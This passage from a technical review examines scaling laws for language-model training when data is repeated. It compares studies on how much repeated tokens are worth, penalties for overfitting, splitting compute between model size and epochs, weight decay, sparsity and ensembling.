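Taken at face value, the fit shows a ceiling on the value of repeated data that depends on the size of the corpus and hardly at all on the size of the model. Multiplying out the exponents gives R* = K·U^(−0.42)·N^(0.01), so model size almost cancels. With 1 billion unique tokens, R* is about 11 whether the model has 100 million or 600 million parameters. With 100 million tokens it is about 30, and with 10 billion about 4. Larger models seem to get less from repetition in the table, but each column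 also gives them more text. Qin and colleagues compared their formula with versions that used only N or only U/N, but not with one that used only U. The intervals are also wide enough that some effect of model size could remain.

The fixed batch size could also make repetition look more valuable on small corpora than it would with a smaller batch. Each parameter update used 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens, about 2.1 million tokens, regardless of corpus size, so one pass over 1 billion tokens gives fewer than 500 updates. A run that short lacks updates as much as it lacks text, and repeated tokens supply updates just as well as fresh ones do. The team lists the fixed batch size as a limitation.

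Qin and colleagues also recommend how many passes to make over the data, based on the number needed to get 90 percent of the gain that repetition can offer. They conclude that four passes suit models of about 3 billion parameters with about 20 unique tokens per parameter, and that larger models and larger corpora need fewer. As they state, this extrapolates to five times the size of their largest model. The recommendation is also approximate, since the published constants imply that reaching 90 percent takes roughly five extra passes.

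The agreement with the older rule is partly a coincidence. Muennighoff and colleagues asked how much worse four passes are than fresh text at equal computation, while Qin and colleagues asked when further passes stop being worth the computation. At 3 billion parameters and 20 unique tokens per parameter, Qin and colleagues' law implies that four passes are worth only as much as fresh text 2.6 times the size of the corpus, compared with 3.7 times under the older law.

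There is some evidence against the extrapolation. For the 8.7-billion-parameter run with four passes over 44 billion tokens, the law predicts a loss about 2 percent above that of the fresh-data run, four times the measured gap. This is a rough check because the corpus and training settings were different. In the team's own test, a fit to models of 14 and 30 million parameters predicted the losses of models up to 600 million with a typical error of about 8 percent, far larger than the differences in loss between three passes and five.

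### Compute-bound, data-bound and model-bound training

The framework is more useful for working out what is holding a model back. For a given model size and corpus, the law defines three losses:

- The loss after one pass, E + A/N^α + B/U^β.
- The limit of endless repetition, E + A/N^α + B/[U(1 + R*)]^β.
- The limit of endless fresh text, E + A/N^α.

For a model with 100 million parameters and 1 billion unique tokens, the fitted constants put the three losses at 4.48, 3.15 and 2.47. Between 4.48 and 3.15, training is compute-bound, because more passes over the data still lower the loss. At 3.15 it is data-bound, and only new text can bring this model's loss closer to 2.47. At 2.47 it is model-bound, and neither new text nor more passes will help.

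A model with a fixed corpus never becomes model-bound in this sense, because repeating the data stops helping first. The compute-bound range also narrows as the model and corpus grow together. Endless repetition would lower the loss by about 0.34 for a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion unique tokens, compared with 1.34 in the smaller example.

These labels assume a fixed model size. The law keeps Chinchilla's separate term for model size, so a larger model lowers the predicted loss in every regime, including the data-bound one. With 1 billion unique tokens, going from 100 million to 600 million parameters lowers the predicted loss under endless repetition from 3.15 to about 2.70. The measurements by Xu and colleagues suggest that an additive law overstates such gains when text is scarce.

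When repeating data lowers a model's loss, it also seems to improve the model's ability. On the benchmarks that Qin and colleagues ran, models with the same validation loss scored about the same whether they had trained on fresh or repeated text.

### Whether a larger corpus tolerates more passes

Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, came to the opposite conclusion about corpus size. They studied D'/U, the factor by which a dataset of size U would have to grow for one pass to match R passes over the original. In the law from Muennighoff and colleagues, this factor depends only on R, but Yan and colleagues proved that in linear regression it also depends on U.

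Their main theorem concerns a model that predicts a noisy number as a weighted sum of d inputs and adjusts the weights after each example. When R is much smaller than log U, the factor is approximately R, so each pass is worth as much as a pass over new data. When R is much larger than log U, the factor levels off at a constant times log U. This is because one pass leaves an error above the noise proportional to (log U)/U, and many passes can reduce it only to σ²d/(2U), where σ² is the variance of the noise. The remaining error comes from having only U noisy examples, so more passes cannot reduce it.

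The theorem assumes that U is large, that the examples are independent, that the inputs vary by at least a fixed amount in every direction, and that R grows no faster than U^0.1. It also assumes that the learning rate stays constant during each run and is set to the best value for that run. Yan and colleagues note that if the learning rate instead decays during training, as it normally does in language models, one pass already comes within a constant factor of the best possible error. The benefit of repetition then has a ceiling that does not grow with U, so in this setting the log U comes largely from the constant learning rate.

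A second result, for data with a few common features and many rare ones, is closer to language. Each example contains one feature. The i-th most common appears with a frequency proportional to i^−(a−b), and the model learns from each appearance at a rate proportional to i^−b. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. After R passes, the model has processed RU examples and has learned about the first (RU)^(1/a) features.
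2. The corpus contains only about the first U^(1/(a−b)) features, since rarer ones are unlikely to appear in it.
3. More passes help until the model has learned everything in the corpus, which happens when R reaches about U^(b/(a−b)).

A larger corpus contains rarer features, and these take more passes to learn. In a simulation with a = 4.5 and b = 1, the fitted exponent was 0.279, close to the predicted 2/7. This version assumes no noise, which removes one of the main reasons repetition might fail.

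The team then trained a language model with about 0.3 billion parameters on five web-text datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens, making 100 passes over each. They estimated the effective data by comparison with a run on 200 billion fresh tokens. It fell below three quarters of the tokens processed after about 0.80 log U + 5.21 passes, where U is the dataset size in billions of tokens. That is about four passes for the smallest dataset and six for the largest. When the learning rate decayed at the end of training, the coefficient of log U was about three times as large. The trend therefore does not depend on a constant learning rate, although the first theorem does.

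This conflicts with the fit from Qin and colleagues, in which R* falls by a factor of 2.6 when the corpus grows tenfold and the model size stays the same. Their paper does not address the conflict, because it describes the theorem as a result about model size, although N in the theorem is the dataset size.

Yan and colleagues provide better evidence on the direction of the trend. They compared repeated runs with a run on fresh text, while Qin and colleagues inferred token values from a fitted curve, where a small error in loss can become a large error in η. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, also compared against fresh-data runs and found that tolerance of repetition rises with training tokens per parameter. That ratio may also matter in the language-model test, which used only one model size. A larger corpus therefore always meant more tokens per parameter, and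 the test cannot separate the two. The effect is modest, since doubling the corpus under the constant learning rate added about half a pass.

### Laws in which repetition never hurts

These laws can never predict a higher loss after many passes than after one, because effective data can level off but never fall below U. But when Chai and Xiong compared repeated runs with one-pass runs on the same amount of text, about a quarter of the repeated runs ended with a higher loss. An effective-data law fitted all their runs with a typical error of 13 percent, and adding a separate penalty for repetition cut the error to 3 percent.

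Lovelace and colleagues found the same failure in models trained on 200 million unique tokens. The scaling law from Muennighoff and colleagues predicted losses that were too low after many passes over the data, and the error was larger for models that were large relative to the corpus. Those models matter most to anyone hoping to make up for scarce text by using a larger model.

Muennighoff and colleagues knew of the problem. Before fitting the law, they removed most of the runs in which extra passes or parameters had raised the loss, but the law still underestimated the loss after 44 passes. They also tried a version in which the exponents α and β shrink with repetition, so that loss can rise again. They fitted this version to 296 runs, including those in which the loss had risen, and it predicted that the returns from repetition would diminish much more slowly than they did.

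They kept the simpler law, arguing that a developer can avoid harm by stopping training when the held-out loss stops falling, using a smaller model or regularising more strongly. This defence is fair during a run but weaker beforehand. The learning-rate schedule is usually set to the planned length of training, so a developer has to choose the number of passes in advance, and a law in which another pass never hurts cannot be used to choose it.

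## When repetition does harm, and how to split compute between model size and epochs

Lovelace and colleagues built a scaling law in which further passes over the data can raise the loss. It uses the Chinchilla law, counting repeated tokens the same as new ones, and adds a penalty for overfitting. Each extra pass shrinks the data term and increases the penalty, so the loss is lowest when the two changes cancel out.

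### An added penalty for overfitting

The team trained hundreds of models on FineWeb, a filtered web corpus. The models had 15 million to 1 billion parameters and trained on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 passes. The runs with repetition cover a narrower range, from 25 to 500 million parameters and from 50 to 800 million unique tokens. The penalty comes from a comparison in four steps:

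1. Fit the Chinchilla law to the 60 runs that made a single pass.
2. Use that fit to predict the loss of each repeated run as if all its tokens were fresh, with D = U × R.
3. Subtract the prediction from the measured loss. What remains is the cost of repetition.
4. Look at how this cost varies. For a given model and corpus it grows as a power of the number of extra passes, R − 1, and it is higher for larger models and smaller corpora.

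The simplest term with these properties has one fitted constant, P:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U·R)^β + P·(R − 1)·N/U

With P = 0.023, this formula explains 95 percent of the variation in loss among the repeated runs, compared with 58 percent for the effective-data law refitted to the same runs.

A second version raises N/U to a fitted power. The power came out at 1.05, so it adds almost nothing. The fullest version has four constants and explains 99 percent of the variation:

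P·(R − 1)^δ·(N/U^γ)^κ

Here δ is 1.68, κ is 1.35 and γ is 0.64. The cost of repetition therefore accelerates, with fifteen extra passes costing about 93 times as much as one. Doubling the model multiplies the penalty by about 2.5, and doubling the corpus divides it by about 1.8. For a model of 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, the fitted constants give:

| Passes | Data term | Penalty | Predicted loss |
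|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.01 | 3.55 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 3.30 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 3.21 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 3.41 |

This model reaches its lowest loss at about eight passes. Sixteen passes take twice as much computation and end with a higher loss, though still much lower than after a single pass.

The form of the penalty transfers to other runs better than its constants do. On FineWeb-Edu, a more heavily filtered corpus, P changed by only 5 percent. On the published runs from Muennighoff and colleagues, the one-constant penalty again fitted better than the effective-data laws. But P was 0.003, about an eighth of its value on FineWeb, and δ was 1.04, so the penalty barely accelerated. Those runs differ from the FineWeb runs in architecture, tokenizer and training settings, and weight decay alone can change P severalfold. I'd trust the form of the penalty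 but refit P for any new training setup.

### Training the model each law favours

A scaling law can fit past training runs well and still lead to poor choices for new ones. Lovelace and colleagues therefore fixed a corpus and a computing budget, found the model size and number of passes that minimised each law's predicted loss, and trained those models. They reported perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

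| Unique tokens | Operations | Chinchilla | Muennighoff and colleagues | Lovelace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10^18 | 25.31 (280M, 12 passes) | 23.91 (500M, 7 passes) | 22.90 (700M, 5 passes) |
| 500 million | 1 × 10^19 | 18.95 (390M, 8 passes) | 18.65 (550M, 6 passes) | 18.48 (700M, 5 passes) |
| 500 million | 2 × 10^19 | 20.44 (700M, 10 passes) | 19.34 (950M, 7 passes) | 17.73 (2.2B, 3 passes) |

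The law with the overfitting penalty did best in all three comparisons. In the last one, according to its fitted constants, going from 700 million parameters and ten passes to 2.2 billion parameters and three passes raises the data term from 0.36 to 0.59, because the model processes fewer tokens. But the model-size term falls from 0.49 to 0.34 and the penalty from 0.35 to 0.14, so the law predicts that the loss falls by 0.12. The measured loss fell by 0.14.

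The lower two rows also show harm from repetition. With 500 million unique tokens, doubling compute while following the Chinchilla law raised perplexity from 18.95 to 20.44.

The evidence from benchmarks is weaker. The winning models also had the lowest average error on 19 language tasks, by about 0.04 to 0.07 bits per byte, but that is about the size of the variation between identical runs. When the team retrained its 700-million-parameter model on 500 million tokens with the same settings, the average error rose from 1.30 to 1.36, while perplexity rose only from 18.48 to 18.52.

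Using a larger model and fewer passes also stops helping eventually. At 250 million unique tokens, the law's predicted optimum for 10^19 operations was a 3-billion-parameter model trained for two passes. That model reached a perplexity of 23.13, slightly worse than the 22.91 from a rerun of the 700-million-parameter model with half the computation. At 500 million tokens, a 5-billion-parameter model trained for two passes reached 18.16, worse than the 2.2-billion-parameter model in the table. The team used the same learning rate and standard weight decay at every size, so these results show the limit of one training recipe. Xu and colleagues, who tuned the settings for each model and corpus, kept getting lower losses from larger models.

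### Opposite advice from two teams

Muennighoff and colleagues advised increasing the number of passes over the data slightly faster than model size. They tested this with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 operations. A model with 27 percent fewer parameters than the Chinchilla-optimal one, trained for correspondingly more passes, reached a lower loss.

Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants in the older law. Muennighoff and colleagues had fitted E, A, B, α and β to points that others had read off a figure in the Chinchilla paper, rather than to their own runs. Both projects trained models on C4, but they used different tokenizers, text processing and training code. Those constants explained only 71 percent of the variation in the 29 single-pass runs, compared with 99 percent for constants refitted to those runs.

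The error matters because the discount on surplus parameters had been compensating for it. With the refitted constants, R_N* rises from 5.31 to 3,294 and the discount practically disappears. The same effective-data formula, fitted to the same runs, then favours larger models and fewer passes than the Chinchilla law does, which reverses the advice without a new theory of overfitting.

This explains the fitted law convincingly, but not the result of the direct test. The two models in that test had about 8.7 and 6.3 billion parameters and were trained for roughly seven and ten passes over the data, respectively. If I put both into the penalty law with the constants that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to the older runs, the two predicted losses differ by less than 0.01. The test probably compared two nearly equivalent choices, in which case its outcome is weak evidence for or against the general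 rule.

A third team's results also favour larger models. *When Data Is Scarce* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) fitted an effective-data law to new runs on C4, including runs with ordinary models. In that fit, repeated tokens lost value faster than surplus parameters. With 1.3 billion unique tokens and about 10^20 operations, the best ordinary model had around 2 billion parameters and was trained for eight passes over the data.

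### The same data or the same computation

A repeated run can look good or bad depending on the run next to it. Chai and Xiong compared each one with two single-pass runs of the same model size:

- The data-matched run makes one pass over the same U tokens. The comparison tells a developer with no more text whether to keep training.
- The compute-matched run makes one pass over D = U × R fresh tokens. The comparison tells a developer how much the lack of new text has cost.

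They trained models of five sizes, from 23 to 361 million parameters, on web text from Common Crawl. Each size had seven training budgets, from 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter, and used 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 passes within each budget. The 175 runs give a measured curve of loss against fresh data for every model size, so the team could look up how many fresh tokens would have produced the loss of a repeated run. Calling that number U_eq, the average value of a repeated token is:

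η = (U_eq − U)/(D − U)

For example, a model labelled 59 million parameters made two passes over 25 billion tokens and reached a loss of 1.0308 bits per byte. On the curve for fresh data, 46.2 billion tokens give the same loss. The second pass was therefore worth 21.2 billion fresh tokens, and η was 0.85. The loss curve is so flat here that shifting the measured loss by 0.002 either way, about the smallest difference the team could resolve, would put η anywhere from 0.63 to 1.12.

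Across the grid, each token in a second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The value after more passes depended heavily on the training budget. At 5 training tokens per parameter, the average value of repeated tokens fell to zero or below by eight passes. At 300 tokens per parameter, it was still about 0.65.

Chai and Xiong call the number of passes at which η reaches one half the critical epoch count:

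R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

R_c is about four to five passes for budgets up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and about ten at 300. Because D includes repeated tokens, the formula is hard to use when only the corpus size, U, is known. Substituting D = U × R_c and solving for R_c gives R_c ≈ 3.7 × (U/N)^0.32. With 1 billion unique tokens, R_c is about eight passes for a model with 100 million parameters and five for one with 400 million.

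The cost relative to fresh data follows an even simpler rule. In bits per byte, the excess loss over the compute-matched run is:

ΔL = 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (R − 1) × N/U

N includes the embeddings, the parameters that represent the vocabulary. z is the same combination as in the one-constant penalty from Lovelace and colleagues, and the exponent is again close to 1. The two teams found nearly the same dependence even though they used different optimisers, corpora and ways of measuring the penalty.

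When a model with 100 million parameters trains for four passes over a corpus of 1 billion tokens, z is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, and the formula gives an excess loss of about 0.006. With 400 million parameters, z is 1.2 and the excess loss is about 0.025. Quadrupling the parameters therefore makes the excess loss from the same repetition a little over four times as large.

The rule explains 96 percent of the variation in excess loss among the 113 repeated runs where that excess was large enough to measure. It did not carry over unchanged to a separate set of runs on mixed text, where Chai and Xiong found an exponent of 0.88 and needed an additional correction for model size. They also trained without weight decay or dropout, which probably made repetition more harmful than it would be under a better training recipe.

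### What a study holds fixed

Some studies report that repetition harms large models sooner, while others find no effect of size or the opposite one. The variable z explains most of this disagreement. It rises with model size if the corpus stays the same, but hardly changes if the corpus grows in proportion to the model.

With the corpus fixed at 1 billion unique tokens, Chai and Xiong trained eight model sizes for up to 32 passes, with a separate run for each number of passes. The three smallest models, from 14 to 59 million parameters, showed no clear rise in loss even after 64 passes. The other five had a definite best point:

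| Parameters | Best number of passes | Lowest measured loss | Change in loss from 1 pass to 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 million | 15.3 | 1.015 | −0.087 |
| 252 million | 7.9 | 0.999 | −0.056 |
| 511 million | 5.8 | 0.993 | −0.009 |
| 1 billion | 4.1 | 0.979 | +0.191 |
| 2 billion | 3.6 | 0.964 | +0.496 |

A pilot run with a small model can therefore lead a developer to choose far too many passes for a larger one. A 127-million-parameter model does best with about 15 passes, but the 2-billion-parameter model had a loss of 1.174 after 16 passes, higher than after one pass. A developer who scales up the model without adding text has to cut the number of passes.

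When each model was trained for its own best number of passes, the 2-billion-parameter model still reached a loss 0.051 lower than the 127-million-parameter model. Adding text helped more than adding parameters. The 1-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 0.955 after one pass over 4 billion fresh tokens, lower than any model in the table reached with 1 billion tokens.

The trend nearly vanished when the corpus grew with the model. With 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs on Common Crawl text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 for models with 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. On GitHub code, it fell from 3.1 to 2.5. A developer who uses a small pilot model to choose the number of epochs for a larger one should therefore shrink the pilot's corpus so that both models have the same number of unique tokens per parameter.

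A third design used 20 training tokens per parameter in total, half of them from a subset that the model processed eight times. The harm from repetition, compared with fresh text, fell from 0.032 at 45 million parameters to 0.022 at 1.2 billion. Chai and Xiong attribute most of this drop to embeddings, which make up a smaller share of a larger model.

*To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (Xue, Fu and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that repeating data harms larger models more. The study trained T5 models, which learn to restore missing pieces of text, on subsets of C4. Each model processed about 34 billion tokens, either in one pass over fresh text, 64 passes over 537 million tokens, or 256 passes over 134 million. The largest model, with 2.8 billion parameters, did worse on 134 million tokens than a 784-million-parameter model did on 537 million, despite using more computation.

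Both z and the computation per token rise when a model grows, so comparing ordinary models cannot show which of them causes the damage. Xue and colleagues separated the two by first changing the number of parameters while keeping computation similar. They halved the parameters by making pairs of layers share them, and doubled the parameters by using a mixture of experts, in which a layer has several alternative blocks and each token uses only some of them. Repetition did less damage to the model with fewer parameters and much more to the mixture of experts. They then kept the parameters fixed and doubled and quadrupled the computation by running the text through the same layers repeatedly. The damage did not clearly increase. These results fit damage that depends on N/U, and they suggest that the number of parameters available to memorise the text matters more than the computation per token.

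The harm was also partly avoidable. After 256 passes, dropout raised the smallest model's accuracy on held-out text from 61.7 to 62.9 percent, compared with 64.5 percent with enough fresh text. With a tuned dropout rate, models trained on the 134 million tokens kept improving as their size increased to 2.8 billion parameters.

Muennighoff and colleagues found little harm from repetition because z was small in their setting. Four passes at about 20 training tokens per parameter leave 5 unique tokens per parameter, so z is 3/5 = 0.6. The rule gives an excess loss of about 0.01 bits per byte, which is small enough to call negligible.

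### Whether repeated tokens are worth more when data is plentiful

One conflict remains. Chai and Xiong found that the value of a repeated token rises with training tokens per parameter, whereas Qin and colleagues found that it falls with unique tokens per parameter. The two ratios are proportional for a fixed number of passes over the data, so the choice of ratio cannot explain the difference.

The most likely cause is that Chai and Xiong read η off measured curves, while Qin and colleagues inferred it from a fitted formula, which magnifies small errors in loss. Their formula for single-pass runs had a typical error of about 4.3 percent. For a model of 100 million parameters and 8 billion tokens, an error of that size could put the inferred amount of data anywhere between 5.5 and 12.4 billion tokens. The possible error also grows with the corpus, so the method is poorly suited to detecting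 a trend with corpus size.

Chai and Xiong also used a fitted law to infer η for their own runs. Those values showed no consistent trend as tokens per parameter increased, whereas the values from measured curves rose. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that η absorbs any error in the single-pass fit, which pushed some of their values above 1.

A simple argument also supports the rising trend. As unique tokens per parameter increase, the harm from repetition falls roughly in proportion. The benefit that fresh tokens would have brought falls much more slowly, with an exponent of about 0.19 in the single-pass fit to Chai and Xiong's grid. The harm therefore shrinks relative to the benefit, and the value of a repeated token gets closer to that of a fresh one.

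I find the measured values more credible, but the two experiments also differ in weight decay, which Qin and colleagues tuned up to 1.6 and Chai and Xiong didn't use. Strong weight decay suppresses overfitting most where data is scarcest, so it could raise the value of repeated tokens there and flatten or reverse the trend. Nobody has measured η against fresh-data curves with weight decay tuned for every run.

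### How to divide a computing budget

For a fixed corpus of U tokens, training compute is C ≈ 6NUR, so extra compute can go to more parameters (N) or more passes (R). Chai and Xiong combined their single-pass fit with the z rule to find the split with the lowest predicted loss at each budget. The best splits used 16 to 24 training tokens per parameter (D/N = UR/N), slightly below the optimum of about 25 for fresh text. Because this ratio stays nearly constant, N and R should both grow roughly as the square root of C. Four times the compute therefore means about twice the parameters and twice the passes.

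This holds until about five or six passes. For 1 billion unique tokens, the predicted loss is lowest at 297 million parameters and 5.6 passes, and every larger budget within the grid gives a higher loss. But the grid excludes runs with fewer than 5 training tokens per parameter, and in the fixed-corpus runs above, the 2-billion-parameter model did best with four passes, or 2 training tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong note that further gains would come from the excluded region.

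The two recent studies are therefore compatible. When compute is modest, model size and the number of passes should both grow with it. Once the number of passes reaches roughly five, additional compute should go to a larger model, and the number of passes should level off and then fall. The penalty law from Lovelace and colleagues has this turning point. The older advice to favour passes over model size probably comes from the borrowed constants.

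An approximate split between model size and epochs is good enough over much of the range. Ignoring the harm from repetition leads to models up to a fifth smaller than the best choice, but by Chai and Xiong's fit it raises loss by at most 0.002 bits per byte before the turning point. Beyond that point, mistakes do more harm, as the difference between perplexities of 20.44 and 17.73 shows.

### Sparse models

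If surplus parameters drive overfitting, a model that uses only part of its parameters might tolerate more repetition. Wu and colleagues tested this with dynamic sparse training. In a model with 50 percent sparsity, half the connections are zero at any time. During training, the method regularly removes the connections with the smallest values and activates others at random, which spreads the learning over a larger pool of parameters. A mixture of experts instead keeps all its parameters and selects some of them for each token.

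The team ran 500 training runs on C4, with 520 million to 2.6 billion unique tokens, up to 16 passes and sparsity of up to 93.75 percent. They counted only the non-zero parameters as N. Their law is the effective-data law with R* depending on the sparsity S:

R*(S) = R* × (1 + λS + σS²)

The fitted value rises from 4.4 for an ordinary model to about 6.9 at 50 percent sparsity. At that sparsity, endless repetition could make a corpus worth 7.9 times its size, compared with 5.4 times without sparsity. The benefit peaks at around 66 percent sparsity. Very high sparsity also limits how much the model gains from additional parameters, so loss is lowest at about 45 to 50 percent.

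Sparsity also changes the best way to split compute between model size and epochs. With 1.3 billion unique tokens and about 10^20 operations, the best sparse model had around 1 billion non-zero parameters and trained for 12 epochs, while the best ordinary model had 2 billion parameters and trained for eight. According to the fitted law, a model with about 60 percent sparsity could match the best loss of any ordinary model on this corpus using 0.68 billion non-zero parameters instead of 2.6 billion, and about an eighth of the compute.

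That saving assumes that hardware skips every multiplication by zero, which current systems mostly don't do. If they skip none, the saving falls from a factor of eight to about three. The law also assumes that another pass over the data never hurts. The team used consistent settings across runs rather than the best settings for each, so better-tuned ordinary models might close part of the gap. The result is promising for small corpora, but the estimates for 13 and 130 billion unique tokens extrapolate far beyond the data.

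## Training methods that get more from the same data

How much a model gains from extra passes over the data and extra parameters depends on the training method. Kim and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which text is limited but computation is not. They applied each method to the same 200 million tokens of web text and measured the lowest held-out loss it could reach.

### Overfitting under the standard settings

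The team first tried more passes over the data and more parameters, with a weight decay of 0.1, a common default since GPT-3. They tuned the learning rate and the number of passes separately for models of 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Both changes helped only up to a point. The loss of the 300-million-parameter model rose after too many passes, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model ended with a higher loss than the 600-million-parameter one. The best loss was 3.75, and a tenfold increase in model size lowered the loss by less than 0.1.

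The architecture may have contributed, since the largest model had only 16 layers, compared with 24 in the 600-million-parameter model, because the team used its software's preset sizes. But overfitting is the more likely cause. When all four models made four passes over the data, the training loss fell steadily with model size while the held-out loss still rose.

### Stronger weight decay

After each update, weight decay shrinks every parameter by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay coefficient. A parameter stays large only if updates from the data keep increasing its magnitude. Patterns found throughout the corpus do this constantly, but a detail found in only one document does it once per pass.

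With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, the effect of a single update takes about 10,000 updates to fade to a third. Eight passes over 200 million tokens take only about 6,000 updates, so the model forgets little. With a weight decay of 3.2, the same fading takes about 310 updates, less than half a pass, and a memorised detail has mostly gone before the model meets it again. (The learning rate falls during training, so fading is slower towards the end.)

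Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes over the data together for each model size. They changed one setting at a time, kept the best result and stopped when no single change helped.

| Parameters | Weight decay | Passes | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 | 0.003 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 | 0.003 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 |

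The best weight decay for the two largest models was about 30 times the usual value. With these settings, the loss fell at every increase in size and followed this curve, where N is in billions of parameters:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

Each doubling of model size roughly halves the remaining gap between the loss and its asymptote of 3.43. The exponent is about three times Chinchilla's, so increasing model size lowers the loss quickly, but the gains soon run out. On this curve, the 1.4-billion-parameter model is within 0.04 of the lowest loss any single model could reach.

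Settings tuned on a small model did not work well for larger ones. When the team reused the weight decay that suited the 150-million-parameter model, the loss no longer fell steadily with size. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern. With 100 million tokens, the best weight decay rose from 0.4 for their smallest model to 3.2 for their largest. With 400 million tokens, it rose from 0.1, the usual value, to 0.8.

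Part of the rise in weight decay offsets a lower learning rate, because the product of the two determines how much each update shrinks the parameters. In the table, the product stays between 0.0024 and 0.0048 while weight decay quadruples. A developer who changes one of these settings should therefore retune the other.

A short trial can also make strong weight decay look worse than it is. In the runs by Kim and colleagues, the loss with strong weight decay fell more slowly at first and dropped below the loss of the weakly regularised run only near the end of training.

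### When strong weight decay is worth its cost

Lovelace and colleagues repeated their grid of runs with a weight decay of 1.0 instead of 0.1 and refitted the overfitting penalty. Its coefficient, P, fell by about 70 percent. But in a single pass over fresh text, the higher weight decay gave a higher loss at every compute budget, so it is a poor choice when text is plentiful.

Their law predicts the budget at which the saving overtakes the cost. It is about 3 × 10^18 operations for 250 million unique tokens and about 10^19 for 500 million. They then trained the model size and number of passes that the law recommended for each setting:

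| Unique tokens | Operations | Perplexity, weight decay 0.1 | Perplexity, weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3 × 10^18 | 23.38 (350M, 6 passes) | 22.93 (350M, 6 passes) |
| 250 million | 5 × 10^18 | 22.91 (700M, 5 passes) | 21.66 (550M, 6 passes) |
| 250 million | 1 × 10^19 | 23.13 (3B, 2 passes) | 20.34 (1B, 6 passes) |
| 500 million | 1 × 10^19 | 18.52 (700M, 5 passes) | 18.75 (830M, 4 passes) |
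| 500 million | 3 × 10^19 | 18.16 (5B, 2 passes) | 16.63 (2.5B, 4 passes) |

The two settings perform similarly near the predicted crossover and diverge beyond it.

The results also show that the advice to use a larger model and fewer passes when computation is plentiful depends largely on weak regularisation. At 10^19 operations and 250 million tokens, stronger weight decay changes the law's predicted optimum from two passes to six, with a model a third of the size.

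As weight decay increased from 0.1 to 0.5, 1.0 and 3.0, the overfitting coefficient fell steadily while the single-pass loss rose. The best weight decay is therefore higher when the compute budget is larger or text is scarcer.

### Averaging separately trained models

If a single large model is already close to its limit, a developer can train several models and average their predictions. This is called an ensemble. Kim and colleagues trained K models that differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of the data, and averaged the scores that each model gives to the possible next tokens. If model k gives token x the probability p_k(x), the ensemble gives it:

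p(x) = [p_1(x) × p_2(x) × … × p_K(x)]^(1/K) / Z

Dividing by Z, the sum of the numerator over all possible tokens, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking the negative logarithm shows that the ensemble's loss equals the average loss of its members plus ln Z. Z is never more than 1, and it equals 1 only when all the members give the same probabilities. The ensemble's loss therefore cannot be higher than the average loss of its members, and it falls further below that average when the members disagree more.

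For ensembles of K models with 300 million parameters each, the loss approached a fitted asymptote of 3.34, and the gap shrank roughly as 1/K. The corresponding asymptote for a single model of unlimited size was 3.43. An ensemble of three, with 900 million parameters in total, already had a loss below 3.43. Two models of 300 million parameters also did better than one model of 600 million.

The best training settings for a member of a large ensemble differ from those for a model used alone. Doubling the passes over the data and halving the weight decay lowered the asymptote of the ensemble's loss from 3.34 to 3.27. A single 300-million-parameter model trained this way had a loss of 3.71, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size. Members trained this way overfit more, but in different ways, so averaging their outputs removes part of the error they don't share.

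Kim and colleagues favour Allen-Zhu and Li's (2023) explanation that when several features each allow a correct prediction, a single model tends to learn only one, while separately trained models happen to learn different ones. Consistent with this, an early experiment that trained ten models jointly as one system improved on a single model by only 0.02. Averaging the ensemble members' parameters instead of their predictions produced models that scored close to chance on benchmarks.

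The size of each ensemble member still matters. According to the fitted curves, even an unlimited number of 150-million-parameter models would have a loss above 3.43. The team therefore combined the two approaches. They estimated the loss with unlimited members for each of four model sizes, then extrapolated from those estimates to unlimited model size, which gave an estimated loss of 3.17.

| Method, on 200 million tokens | Loss | Basis |
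|---|---|---|
| Best single model with the usual weight decay | 3.75 | measured |
| Best single 300-million-parameter model | 3.57 | measured |
| Single model of unlimited size | 3.43 | extrapolated |
| Eight 300-million-parameter models | 3.32 | measured |
| Unlimited 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 | extrapolated |
| Unlimited models of unlimited size | 3.17 | extrapolated |

The models with lower loss also did better on downstream tasks. The largest regularised single model averaged 60.7 percent on three question-answering and reasoning benchmarks, and an ensemble of five models of that size averaged 64.4 percent. The standard error of each score was about 0.7 points.

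### What "5.17 times less data" means

Kim and colleagues express the combined result as a saving in data. To calculate it, they found the standard recipe's best loss on 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve to the four results. The standard recipe would need about 1.03 billion tokens, or 5.17 times 200 million, to reach a loss of 3.17.

That corpus size is inside the measured range, so most of the uncertainty is in the 3.17 estimate. The estimate for a single model comes from fitting a curve with three constants to only four losses, so a poor fit would be hard to detect. Refitting the curve to runs with other random seeds moved the asymptote by at most 0.02, but that checks only for random noise, not whether the curve keeps its shape beyond 1.4 billion parameters. The combined estimate is an extrapolation from other extrapolations, and the team did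 not test its stability. They advise treating all these asymptotes as rough estimates.

An error of 0.05 in the 3.17 would put the data saving between about 4.4 and 6.1 times. The measured savings are safer to quote. They were 2.09 times for the largest regularised single model, compared with an asymptote of 2.29 times for single models, and 3.75 times for an ensemble of five such models.

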